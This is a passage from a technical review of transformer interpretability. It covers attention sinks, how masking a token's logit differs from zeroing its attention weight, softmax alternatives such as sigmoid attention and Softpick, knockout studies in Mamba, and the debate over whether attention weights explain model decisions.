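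Huynh and colleagues' distractor test would suit this comparison because it has thousands of examples and can detect gains as well as losses. If zeroing the text's attention weights on the distractors also corrected about 47% of the wrong answers, removing the distractors' content would be enough to explain the gain. If zeroing corrected far fewer, the extra weight on the remaining sources would probably explain part of the gain, though the difference could also arise because zeroing shortens the head outputs. The T5 results can't replace this test, because T5's decoder normalizes attention to input and output tokens separately.

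## What do attention sinks show about high attention that passes on little?

Some attention sinks receive nearly all of a head's attention but pass on almost nothing, so high attention to one token can suppress the contributions of other tokens without carrying information. Other sinks pass on a lot. The two kinds look alike in an attention map, but zeroing their values or masking their logits has different effects.

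Sinks are common. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of several language models in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention, on average, in over 90% of heads. The usual explanation is that the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. If the head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero, and the residual stream passes through almost unchanged.

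### What each cut should do to an empty sink

Suppose a head gives a share $m$ of its attention to a sink whose value vector $v_s$ is close to zero. Zeroing that vector, which is equivalent to zeroing every weight on the sink, barely changes the head's output. Masking the sink's logit multiplies the output by about $1/(1-m)$. At $m = 0.99$, the contribution of every other token becomes about 100 times larger. Any damage from masking such a sink must come from this increase, because the sink itself contributed almost nothing.

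Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a strong sink can only switch a head off if its value is small. Suppose each query gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, the head output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other sources can add at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ to the output, so there is little for the sink's value to cancel against, and

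$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 8$, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.18. But if the sink gets only half of the attention, the limit rises to 8.2, which is longer than any value vector in the example and so doesn't constrain the sink's value. A head with a weaker sink could also produce a small output if ordinary values cancel.

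### Two small models with different sinks

Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on a conditional damping task to see whether training produces empty sinks. The input was 32 random vectors, and the head had to output zero for each token whose vector had a positive dot product with a fixed direction. It had to reproduce the vector of every other token, so it couldn't solve the task by always outputting zero. The head learned to send attention from the tokens that needed a zero output to one token, whose value shrank towards zero. It did not learn to make several values cancel. The sink formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a zero output, and it also formed when the task required a reduced output instead of zero.

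The interventions used a close variant of this task, in which the model adds the head's output to each token's own vector. The head had to add nothing to some tokens, leaving them unchanged, and cancel the others to zero. Token 0 was a spare token with fixed content that didn't count towards the score. Tokens that needed no update put 99.29% of their attention on token 0, while the others put 1.22% there. After the output projection, token 0's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

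A second model, with two layers, was trained on the opposite task: finding one source token in the input and adding a rotated copy of its vector to every token. Both layers learned to give the source more than 90% of the attention. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast sink. They call the kind that passes on little an adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" instruction in computing. A plainer name for it is "null sink."

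The table gives each model's mean squared error after different edits. Fesser and colleagues removed attention to the sink by setting its weight to zero and renormalising the other weights, which is equivalent to masking the sink's logit.

| Edit | Null sink | Broadcast sink, layer 1 | Broadcast sink, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
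| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

As predicted, zeroing the null sink's value has no effect, while removing the sink makes the error nearly eight times as large. Removal does this because it increases the weights on the other sources, by about 140 times for a token that gave the sink 99.29% of its attention. Giving the sink an ordinary value does even more damage. The connection to the sink can therefore transmit a value, and it normally passes on almost nothing only because the sink's value is near zero.

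For the broadcast sink, zeroing the value does more damage than removing the attention, especially in layer 1. Both edits remove the sink's content, so losing that content can't explain the difference. In layer 1, even replacing the sink's value with an unrelated token's keeps the error down to 0.255. That layer seems to depend more on receiving a value of the usual kind than on receiving this particular one, and renormalising the remaining attention supplies a substitute, while zeroing does not.

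The input-specific content moves in layer 2. When the sink's value was replaced with its value from another input, the model's answer shifted towards the correct answer for that other input, and the error measured against that correct answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Replacing an ordinary token's value changed the output by a similar amount but raised that error to 2.12.

### Both kinds in trained vision models

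The same two kinds of sink also appear in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, a large model from Meta, Fesser and colleagues found one cluster of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. A second cluster, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token.

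They then edited the sinks and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Zeroing a null sink's value changed them little, while removing the attention to it changed them much more, as in the small model. For broadcast sinks, both edits changed the vectors substantially.

Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image worked almost as well as keeping the original. Most of what these sinks deliver is therefore the same for every image, much like a constant that the layer adds each time. Such a sink receives high attention, has a value of normal size and clearly affects the model, yet it carries little information about the image.

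### Retraining with a gate

If null sinks exist because a head has no other way to switch itself off, they should disappear when the head is given another way. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers with gated attention, which multiplies each number in a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The factors depend on the token that receives the output.

They also tried a separate global pathway, which pools information from all tokens and returns it to each one without using a sink. During training, a penalty discouraged ordinary attention from sending the same update to every token. The counts in the table are averages per image, summed over heads and layers.

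| Model | Null sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.602 |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.610 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.549 |
| Gating, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.606 |

Gating eliminated the null sinks but produced about 40 times as many broadcast sinks. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the gate took over suppression and that the model moved more of its shared computation into broadcast sinks.

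Another possible reading is that some of the 3.80 are sinks that deliver almost nothing despite having ordinary values. The classification uses the length of the value vector, but in a gated model the gate acts after the values have been combined and can shrink the output to nearly zero. Zeroing the sinks' values in the trained model would show how many have any effect.

The fall in null sinks also depends on how a sink is defined. Fesser and colleagues counted a sink when at least 90% of queries gave the same token at least half of their attention. When they required all queries to do so, the ordinary model had only 0.02 null sinks per image, so gating had almost nothing to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under the stricter definition. Each row comes from a single training run, and the two models with the global pathway also started from different scaling settings, so small differences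 in accuracy mean little.

### A robot policy that reacts more to zeroing

Zeroing a sink may do harm even when its value is small. Zheng and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, on five simulated kitchen tasks. The start token in its input looks like a null sink. In layer 1, it receives 78% of the attention from the tokens that represent planned actions, but its value has a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

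Zeroing that value should therefore have done little. It changed the planned actions far more than masking the start token's logit did:

| Edit to the start token | Median change in planned actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Mask its logit | 0.036 | 116 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Use its value from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |

Part of the explanation is that a token's contribution depends on its attention weight times its value. In layer 1, the start token contributes about 0.78 × 0.73 = 0.57. All the language tokens together receive 11.2% of the attention, so they contribute at most about 0.112 × 6.19 = 0.69, and less if their values point in different directions. By this rough estimate, the start token contributes about as much as the whole instruction in that layer, despite its short value. In layer 0, its value isn't especially short,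 with a length of 10.64 against a median of 20.43 for image tokens.

The last row of the table shows that replacing the start token's value with one from another scene has almost no effect, so the value carries little information about the current scene. The start token acts much like the broadcast sinks in DINOv2-G, which also contribute a nearly constant vector.

Zeroing raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4). Masking raised it by 3.6 points, but the interval (−1.5 to 8.7) includes zero, so only zeroing clearly helped. In a second run of the same tasks, zeroing gained only 6.0 points. It also raised successes from 99 to 118 out of 250 on five reversed tasks, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it.

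It is unclear why removing a constant should help. In the second run, when the robot succeeded both with and without the edit, it took an average of 393 steps with the value zeroed and 443 without. Its planned actions also differed more from one another with the value zeroed. The start token may have been damping the robot's movements, so that some attempts ran out of time. Zheng and colleagues found that scaling the value changed the size of the actions in this version of the model but not in another, and they do not settle on a cause.

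They did test one explanation for the small effect of masking, that renormalisation rebuilds what the start token normally adds, but the results don't support it. Let $B$ be the start token's contribution to the layer's output, and $C$ the extra contribution from the other sources when masking enlarges their weights. Zeroing removes $B$, while masking removes $B$ and adds $C$, so masking would change almost nothing if $C$ were close to $B$. As reported earlier, though, masking changed the layer's output almost twice as much as zeroing did on average, so renormalisation did not come close to restoring the original output. The averages leave out queries that gave the start token more than 99.99% of their attention in any head, because the calculation becomes unstable there. This excluded about half the queries in layer 1, but including them would probably have made the change under masking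 even larger.

It could still be partly right. Suppose $B$ is (1, 0) and $C$ is (1, 2). Masking changes the output by (0, 2), which is twice as long as the change from zeroing, (−1, 0). But if later layers use only the first number, masking has no effect on them and zeroing does. The other sources would have restored the part that matters and added something that later layers ignore. Zheng and colleagues measured the total length of each change, so they couldn't detect this. They would need to add back separate parts of $C$ and follow each one through to the robot's actions.

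### A token can be called a sink and not behave like one

Earlier work on this kind of robot model called the first and last of the 50 planned actions "sinks" because both attract extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that the excess is small. Together the two tokens receive 5.4% of the attention that goes to planned actions, compared with 4.0% if it were spread evenly. The excess comes mostly from the model's encoding of position, since removing that encoding in the first layer lowered the share to 4.0%.

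The two tokens' value vectors are of ordinary length, and each token contributes about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the average planned action. But masking both tokens raised successes from 113 to 121 out of 250, and zeroing their values raised them to 120. Neither change is statistically clear. Masking also enlarges the remaining attention weights, while zeroing leaves them unchanged. The two interventions could hardly have differed much in this case, because the tokens received 5.4% of the attention, so masking them enlarged the other weights by less than 6%.

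Replacing the contents of these tokens did less harm than doing the same for two other planned actions. Some of the difference may arise because the robot carries out only the first five actions of each plan, so it never performs the last one.

### Image generators

Results for text-to-image models are mixed, partly because they depend on what researchers measure. Wu and Summa studied Stable Diffusion 3, which starts from random noise and refines it into an image over many steps. For each head and step, they identified the most-attended token and masked its logit.

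Masking an attention sink in an image generator changed the picture without measurably changing how well it matched the prompt. On 553 prompts, masking the top token in one middle layer changed a standard score for prompt match by −0.0005, with an interval that included zero. In a separate test on 64 prompts, masking one sink produced a visual difference of 0.347, on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.053 for masking one random token.

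This comparison matched the number of tokens but not the attention they received. The strongest sinks in that layer received almost 10% of the attention, while an average token among more than 4,000 gets about 0.02%. One would therefore expect masking the sink to have a bigger effect even if the sink had no special role.

Wu and Summa also replaced values with zeros, an average value or a blend, and again found no effect on how well images matched their prompts. But they used only 32 prompts and appear to have targeted the first token in the sequence, which was the most-attended token less than 0.2% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the real sinks.

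In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of edit to the real sinks in the 50 most sink-dominated heads of three models. FLUX.1 and Z-Image refine noise into an image, as Stable Diffusion does, while Infinity-2B builds an image from coarse to fine, with each stage attending to earlier ones. The table shows the average change across four scores for image quality and fit to the prompt.

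| Edit | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from the sinks' logits | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Set the sinks' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Remove the heads entirely | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

Subtracting 10 from a sink's pre-softmax logit is almost the same as masking it. A single sink would drop from 90% of the attention to about 0.04%. Zeroing the sink's values did more damage than this subtraction in all three models, the reverse of what happens with a null sink.

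A likely reason for this difference, as with the small broadcast model, is that the other sources partly fill the gap after the logit edit but can't after zeroing. Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the sinks' values carry useful information. They may, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the logit edit also blocks almost all of that information. The differences in FLUX.1 and Z-Image are also small, at 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points.

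Infinity-2B has the most important sink of the three. Its first token represents the whole image at the coarsest scale. Removing it from the first stage onwards cut the model's prompt-following score from 64.56 to 11.37, but removing it only from the fourth stage onwards left the score at 62.90. By then, later tokens had presumably already received the relevant information from it. A token can therefore be an essential source of information early in the calculation and nearly dispensable afterwards, even though it still attracts attention.

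### Attention freed from one sink can go to another

Removing a sink does not necessarily help the source tokens that researchers care about. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that answer questions about images. In seven of them, a few image tokens outside the relevant object received a quarter to four-fifths of the attention on the image. These models also have a text sink, usually near the start of the prompt.

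The image sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. To test whether this similarity causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key in four models. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

They next removed the shared direction from the image sinks' keys, which lowers the sinks' logits without changing their values. In the same four models, the text sink's share of attention from the question rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while the relevant object's share stayed about the same. Growth by a common factor explains this well. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's share rose from 44% to 65%, a factor of about 1.5. The same factor would raise a relevant object's share from 1% to only 1.5%.

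The models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The image sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image. Attention to the relevant object rose by as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. The image sinks had been taking attention that the object could have had, but the object's information wasn't what limited the answer. This is good evidence that the sinks don't functionally block the object in these models, at least on this test.

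Gemma-4, a Google model, is an exception. Most of its layers let each token attend only to a limited span of nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink. Image tokens act as the sink instead, but their values are of ordinary size, and changing their keys alters the model's output much more. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted within that span, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text.

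Deliberately redirecting attention can show whether a drop in accuracy comes from displaced attention or from lost content. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *VisiPruner* with LLaVA-v1.5 7B, another model that answers questions about images. Blocking the text's attention to all 576 image tokens in the first two layers lowered accuracy on a set of questions from 61.95% to 57.41%. When they instead moved all of that attention onto one randomly chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98%.

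Accuracy at that stage therefore didn't depend on the contents of the other 575 image tokens. It depended on keeping the text tokens' attention from going to more text. In the middle layers, blocking the image tokens lowered accuracy to 51.73%, and the same edit of moving the attention onto one token lowered it to 49.42%, so the text tokens were receiving specific content from the image tokens there.

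Fan and colleagues describe the early image tokens as stabilisers that transmit no meaningful content. Their test doesn't quite prove that, because the one remaining image token still delivers its value at full strength. They also report that image and text values differ a lot in the first layer, so the text tokens may depend on a component that all image values share, as the robot depends on the constant from its start token. Zeroing the remaining token's value would test whether the text tokens depend on that value.

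### Consequences for blocking

The null sink in the small model is a clear case of functional blocking. High attention to it leaves little for other sources, which do harm when they are attended to, and the sink matters in no other way. So a transformer can learn to use attention purely for suppression. Shao and Nakashole proposed that T5 has a source that suppresses others while also passing on its own information, but neither of the small models contains such a source.

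The question in T5's encoder resembles a null sink in one way, because masking it does more damage than zeroing its attention weights. But zeroing a null sink's weights does no damage, whereas zeroing the question's weights does, which shows that T5 uses the question's content. The sink results make it more plausible that a source whose content is used could also suppress other sources, but they don't show that the question does so.

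T5's decoder looks more like the broadcast sinks, because masking the database structure there did less damage than zeroing it. The same was true of the broadcast sink in the small model, the sinks in the image generators and, for planned actions, the robot's start token. This fits the earlier suggestion that the sources in T5's decoder share a component, an explanation that doesn't depend on blocking.

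Researchers therefore need to know what a sink delivers before they can interpret a cut that removes it. If the first token of a prompt is a null sink, masking it tests the effect of giving the other tokens more weight. If the first token delivers a constant that later layers rely on, masking it also removes that constant, and the two effects may offset each other. Several of the language-model cuts described earlier probably mask the first token along with the content they are meant to test.

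The robot's start token shows that the attention map and the length of the value aren't enough to tell what a sink passes on. A better check is to multiply the attention weight by the length of the projected value, then set the value to zero, and then replace it with the same token's value from another input. If zeroing does nothing, the sink passes on nothing. If zeroing does harm but the swap doesn't, the sink passes on a constant. If both do harm, it passes on something specific to the input. Each head and layer has to be checked separately, because a single model such as DINOv2-G contains both null and broadcast sinks, and intervening on all layers at once removes both kinds together.

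## Does suppression between sources disappear when weights need not sum to one?

Suppression inside a head disappears only if each source's weight depends only on its own logit. Letting the weights sum to less than one isn't enough. Several replacements for softmax allow that but still divide every weight by a shared total, so masking one source changes the weights on the others.

### Attention without a shared total

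Some models apply a function to each logit separately:

$$a_{ij} = f(s_{ij})$$

ReLU attention uses $\max(0, s)$, and sigmoid attention uses $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both functions give zero at minus infinity. Masking the logits of the blocked sources $B$ therefore removes their terms and leaves the rest alone:

$$y_i^{L} = \sum_{j \in R} f(s_{ij})\, v_j = y_i^{W}$$

Without normalisation, masking a logit and zeroing its weight give the same head output. The next layer therefore receives identical vectors, and the two cuts have the same effect through the rest of the model. If T5 had used unnormalised attention, Shao and Nakashole would have found no gap between the cuts. In a softmax model, any such gap must come from normalisation.

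In the earlier example, "The Colosseum is in", the logits were 2 for "Colosseum", 1 for "in" and 0 for the other two words. The sigmoid weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.50. Raising the logit of "Colosseum" to 3 raises its own weight to 0.95 and leaves the other weights unchanged, whereas under softmax it halved the weight on "in".

The drawback of sigmoid weights is that nothing limits their total. With 4,000 sources and every logit at 0, they sum to 2,000. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) identifies the resulting large outputs at the start of training as the central problem with the method. Fesser and colleagues note that adding a suitable bias to the logits can control these outputs. Other versions divide by the number of sources, and the two cuts still match if the program doesn't recount the sources after masking.

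Sources can also affect each other outside the head. Suppose source A contributes (3, 0) to a token's vector and source B contributes (0, 1). If layer normalisation scales the sum to length 1, B's part becomes 0.32, whereas without A it would be 1. This happens under either cut, so comparing the cuts can't detect it.

### Weights that sum to less than one but still compete

Softmax with a null option adds one term to the denominator:

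$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The extra term acts like a source whose value is always zero. Some models fix $b$ at 0, and others learn it for each head. A head can output almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on this term. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* that the term reduces the total weight on real tokens but preserves their relative shares.

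Sources therefore still compete for attention. Masking sources that held a share $m$ of the attention multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-m)$, although part of the freed attention goes to the null option. With $b = 0$, masking "Colosseum" raises the weight on "in" from 0.21 to 0.48, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.58 under softmax.

Masking a source increases the other weights less when the null option takes more of the attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, Wang found that the null option took 54% of the attention on average. If a source held 60% of the attention left for real tokens, masking it would multiply the other weights by 1.38, compared with 2.5 without a null option.

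Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a different rule:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_m |e^{s_{im}} - 1|}$$

In Softpick, a source with a negative logit gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so it can reduce the weights on other sources without passing anything on. If one source has a logit of 3 and 1,000 others have logits of −3, the first gets a weight of about 0.02. It would get a weight of 1 if the others were absent. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that this effect weakens Softpick on long texts.

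Softpick's formula also complicates logit masking. A logit of minus infinity adds 1 to the denominator, while a logit of 0 adds nothing. In the Colosseum example, "in" starts with a weight of 0.21. Setting the logit of "Colosseum" to minus infinity raises that weight to 0.63, and setting it to 0 raises it to 1. The usual mask of minus infinity therefore leaves part of the blocked source's influence in place.

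### A task that softmax can solve only with a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax forces a sink to form in one simple task. Each input begins with a start token that has no content. One later token is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger.

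The main theorem covers a model with a single softmax head and nothing else. It assumes that separate markers identify the start token, the trigger and the ordinary tokens, and that the random content has a bounded probability density. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error below $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{i,\text{start}} \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

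at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token gives a fixed share of its attention to tokens with content. Its output must still be zero, so the values of those tokens must be close to zero. But the trigger uses the same value vectors, and it couldn't output their average if they were that small.

ReLU attention avoids the conflict. One construction divides the weights at position $i$ by $i-1$ and sets the queries and keys so that the logit is 1 when the trigger attends to any token except the start token, and 0 otherwise. The trigger then outputs exactly the required average. Every other token has weights of zero, so it outputs zero without attending to the start token. When Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax models formed sinks and the ReLU models didn't, at comparable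 accuracy.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had strong sinks.

The proof doesn't need the weights to sum to exactly one. It needs their total to stay above some fixed positive amount, and it needs an added source never to raise an existing weight. A null option removes that minimum total, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the sources still compete. The minimum total and the shared denominator are separate properties:

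| Attention rule | Can every weight be close to zero? | Does masking one logit change the other weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | Yes |
| Softmax with a null option | Yes | Yes |
| Softpick | Yes | Usually |
| Sigmoid or ReLU, not normalised | Yes | No |

### What happens to sinks in trained language models

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares sigmoid attention with and without normalisation. When each weight was divided by the sum of the sigmoids, 30.24% of heads had a sink on the first token. Without the division, only 0.44% did, and the validation loss was slightly lower (3.70 against 3.74). Normalisation alone doesn't guarantee sinks, though, since a model that computed its attention scores with a small neural network had none with or without it.

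Softpick also removed sinks. Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 63% of heads had sinks in a softmax model with 340 million parameters and 15% in one with 1.8 billion, but none did in the matching Softpick models. Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest internal values are, was 33,511 in the smaller softmax model and 341 in the Softpick model of the same size.

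The smaller Softpick model performed about as well as softmax, but the larger one did worse. Its training loss was 0.12 higher, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. At the end of training, 21% of its heads produced almost no output on at least 95% of tokens. A head that can switch off completely may be harder for training to switch back on.

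Zuhri and colleagues also compared several rules in shorter runs of the smaller model:

| Attention rule | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% |
| Positive logits only, normalised | 25.6% |
| Null option, fixed | 16.4% |
| Null option, learned | 8.8% |
| Softmax with a gate on the output | 2.0% |
| Softpick | 0.0% |

Some sinks remained even when a null option made them unnecessary. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) offer a possible reason in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. Under softmax, training raises a source's logit only if that source helps more than the weighted average of all the sources, so a small early lead tends to grow. In a simplified model with a classification loss, they proved that all the attention ends up on one source, even when spreading it evenly would also work. With a regression loss, attention concentrated only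 partially. They didn't see the same effect with separate sigmoids or ReLUs, which don't involve this average.

A strong sink can therefore be a by-product of training rather than something the task requires. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that some tasks require one, but it doesn't show that most sinks in real models arose for that reason.

### Removing a source or redistributing its weight

Wang separated two abilities that softmax lacks, attending to nothing and filtering noise out of the values, by training language models of 10 to 350 million parameters. A learned null option let a model attend to nothing. To filter noise, a gate multiplied each value by a number between 0 and 1 that depended on that value.

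The null option lowered the validation loss by 0.0185 in the smallest models and 0.0052 at 124 million parameters. At 350 million, the three runs varied too much to give a clear figure. Adding the better of two gates lowered the loss by a further 0.0036 in the smallest models and 0.0089 in the largest. So being able to attend to nothing doesn't fix everything wrong with softmax's weighted average.

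The null option also reduced the harm from corrupted content. Wang corrupted the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors by adding parts of unrelated texts. At one moderate level of corruption, loss rose by 0.110 in the 124-million-parameter softmax model but by only 0.021 in the null-option model. The corrupted sources received 36% of the attention in the softmax model and 20% in the null-option model. This suppression is useful, but it comes from a source that has no content.

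Multiplying a value by a gate $g$ acts like partly zeroing its weight, and adding $\log g$ to the logit acts like partly masking it. As a control, Wang tried the same gate in both places. It lowered the loss by 0.0037 to 0.0069 when applied to the values. It brought no measurable benefit in the logits, where training left it almost fully open, with average settings of 0.987 to 0.999.

The models evidently benefited from removing a source's content without redistributing its weight to other sources. Redistribution may still be useful even though a gate in the logits adds little, because an ordinary softmax head can already lower a source's logit through its key.

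Muhammad and colleagues found the opposite preference in Mask2Cause, which uses its learned gates as its estimate of the causal links between time series. They compared the standard version, which adds the logarithm of each gate to the logit and so renormalises the weights, with one that multiplies the softmax weights by the gates and leaves them unnormalised. The scores give the probability that the model ranks a true link above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing:

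| Test data | Renormalised | Unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| CausalTime (series modelled on real recordings) | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.06 |
| Mixed Physics (simulated series) | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |

The difference is clear on Mixed Physics but within the spread of results on CausalTime. Muhammad and colleagues think the unnormalised version does worse because closing a gate shrinks the head's output. Training may then keep gates open to preserve the size of the output, which works against the penalty meant to close them.

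They also argue that the logarithm gives small gates a stronger training signal. At a gate of 0.01, the logit responds about 100 times as strongly as it would without the logarithm. But the softmax then makes the weight proportional to the gate again. Let $w$ be the renormalised weight and $G$ the share of attention that all the gates together let through. The renormalised weight responds more strongly than the unnormalised one only by a factor of

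$$\frac{1-w}{G}$$

If the gates let through half of the attention, that is at most 2. This step removes most of the apparent advantage in the gradient.

A third possibility is that the unnormalised version never fully closes a link, because a blocked variable's key stays in the softmax denominator, as it does under weight zeroing. The comparison shows that renormalising can help a model learn which links to keep. It doesn't show whether a trained model depends on one source suppressing another, and it doesn't test attention without normalisation, because the unnormalised version still uses a softmax.

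### Attention cuts without softmax

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* by Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) is the closest thing to a knockout study without normalisation. Mamba models carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention, but each layer can be rewritten as a table of weights between tokens. These weights have no shared denominator, so setting one to zero leaves the others unchanged.

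Endy and colleagues cut these links in windows of nine layers, using 672 factual prompts that all their main models completed correctly, and compared the results with GPT-2. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every model. Renormalisation can't have caused the drop in Mamba, which makes it more likely that the similar drops Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 came mainly from losing the subject's information. Cutting access to the first token had a marked effect only in GPT-2, as expected if the Mamba models have no sink there.

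Some cuts also improved Mamba's predictions. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They leave the cause open, but it can't be freed attention, because Mamba has no fixed total of attention to redistribute. Even a very large gain after a cut is therefore weak evidence that sources compete for weight.

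Mamba also shows that one token can suppress another without normalisation. The weight on an earlier token includes a decay factor for each token in between. If one of those tokens multiplies the running state by 0.1, the contributions of all tokens before it shrink to a tenth. The knockout leaves these decay factors in place, so it doesn't measure this kind of suppression.

No published study appears to have run attention knockout on a transformer with unnormalised sigmoid or ReLU attention. The other results in this section concern sinks, training and learned gates. They don't show that a trained softmax model relies on suppression between two meaningful sources, as Shao and Nakashole propose T5 does.

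Varre and colleagues come closest to testing this, using a small classifier. Any single token in its input was enough to identify the correct class. Yet in a softmax model with one layer and one head, changing one token could easily reverse the prediction. That token apparently received so much weight that it outweighed the others, which still indicated the correct class. The effect faded as they added heads and layers. They also changed the token's content rather than cutting attention to it.

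Varre and colleagues also used two 7-billion-parameter language models that would suit a larger test. Their training was closely matched, but one uses softmax and the other unnormalised sigmoids. The softmax heads concentrated more of their attention on a single token. Researchers could cut the same links between facts and answers in both models, using masking and weight zeroing separately in the softmax model and the single equivalent cut in the sigmoid model. If the cut harmed the sigmoid model about as much as weight zeroing harmed the softmax model, the extra damage from masking would seem to come from renormalisation. However, the two models may have learned different ways of recalling the same fact, so the comparison would still need the single-layer tests proposed for T5.

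## Is the information in the attention pattern or in the content it selects?

The information can be in either. When typing errors damage the words in a prompt, copying the attention pattern from a clean prompt doesn't repair the answer, because the heads still receive damaged content. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow or red, the content at "banana" is the same in both cases, and the difference is in which heads attend to it.

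### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Researchers first approached this question by debating whether high attention weights show why a model made a decision. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this on models that assign a topic to a question or a rating to a review. Their main models used a recurrent network, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary, rather than a transformer. The network produced a vector for each sentence, one attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a linear classifier made the decision from that average.

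They set the largest weight in this layer to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, which is equivalent to masking its logit. For comparison, they did the same to a random weight. Removing the largest weight changed about 9% of decisions on Yahoo Answers, 10% on Amazon and Yelp, and 14% on IMDB. Neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents, which is surprising because the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences.

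Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights so that the average wouldn't shrink in a way that never happened in training. But this choice can hardly explain the result. With only one attention head before the classifier, rescaling changes only the vector's length, which multiplies every class score by the same factor. The top class therefore stays the same, unless the classifier also adds constants to the scores, which may change their order.

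Redundancy better explains an unchanged decision. As derived earlier, masking changes a head's output by $m(\bar v_B - \bar v_R)$, which is small when the remaining sentences have similar content to the masked one. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't show that the top sentence contributed nothing.

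Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one at a time until the model's decision changed, starting with either the largest weights or those with the largest gradients. A weight's gradient measures how much a small change in that weight affects the model's confidence in its decision. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did.

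This result favours content over pattern. If $y$ is the weighted average and $v_j$ the vector of source $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_j} = \nabla_y d \cdot v_j$$

The source's own weight $a_j$ affects the gradient only through $y$. Ranking sources by gradient mostly orders them by how well their content supports the decision, and this ranking predicted the effect of removing them better than the size of the weights did.

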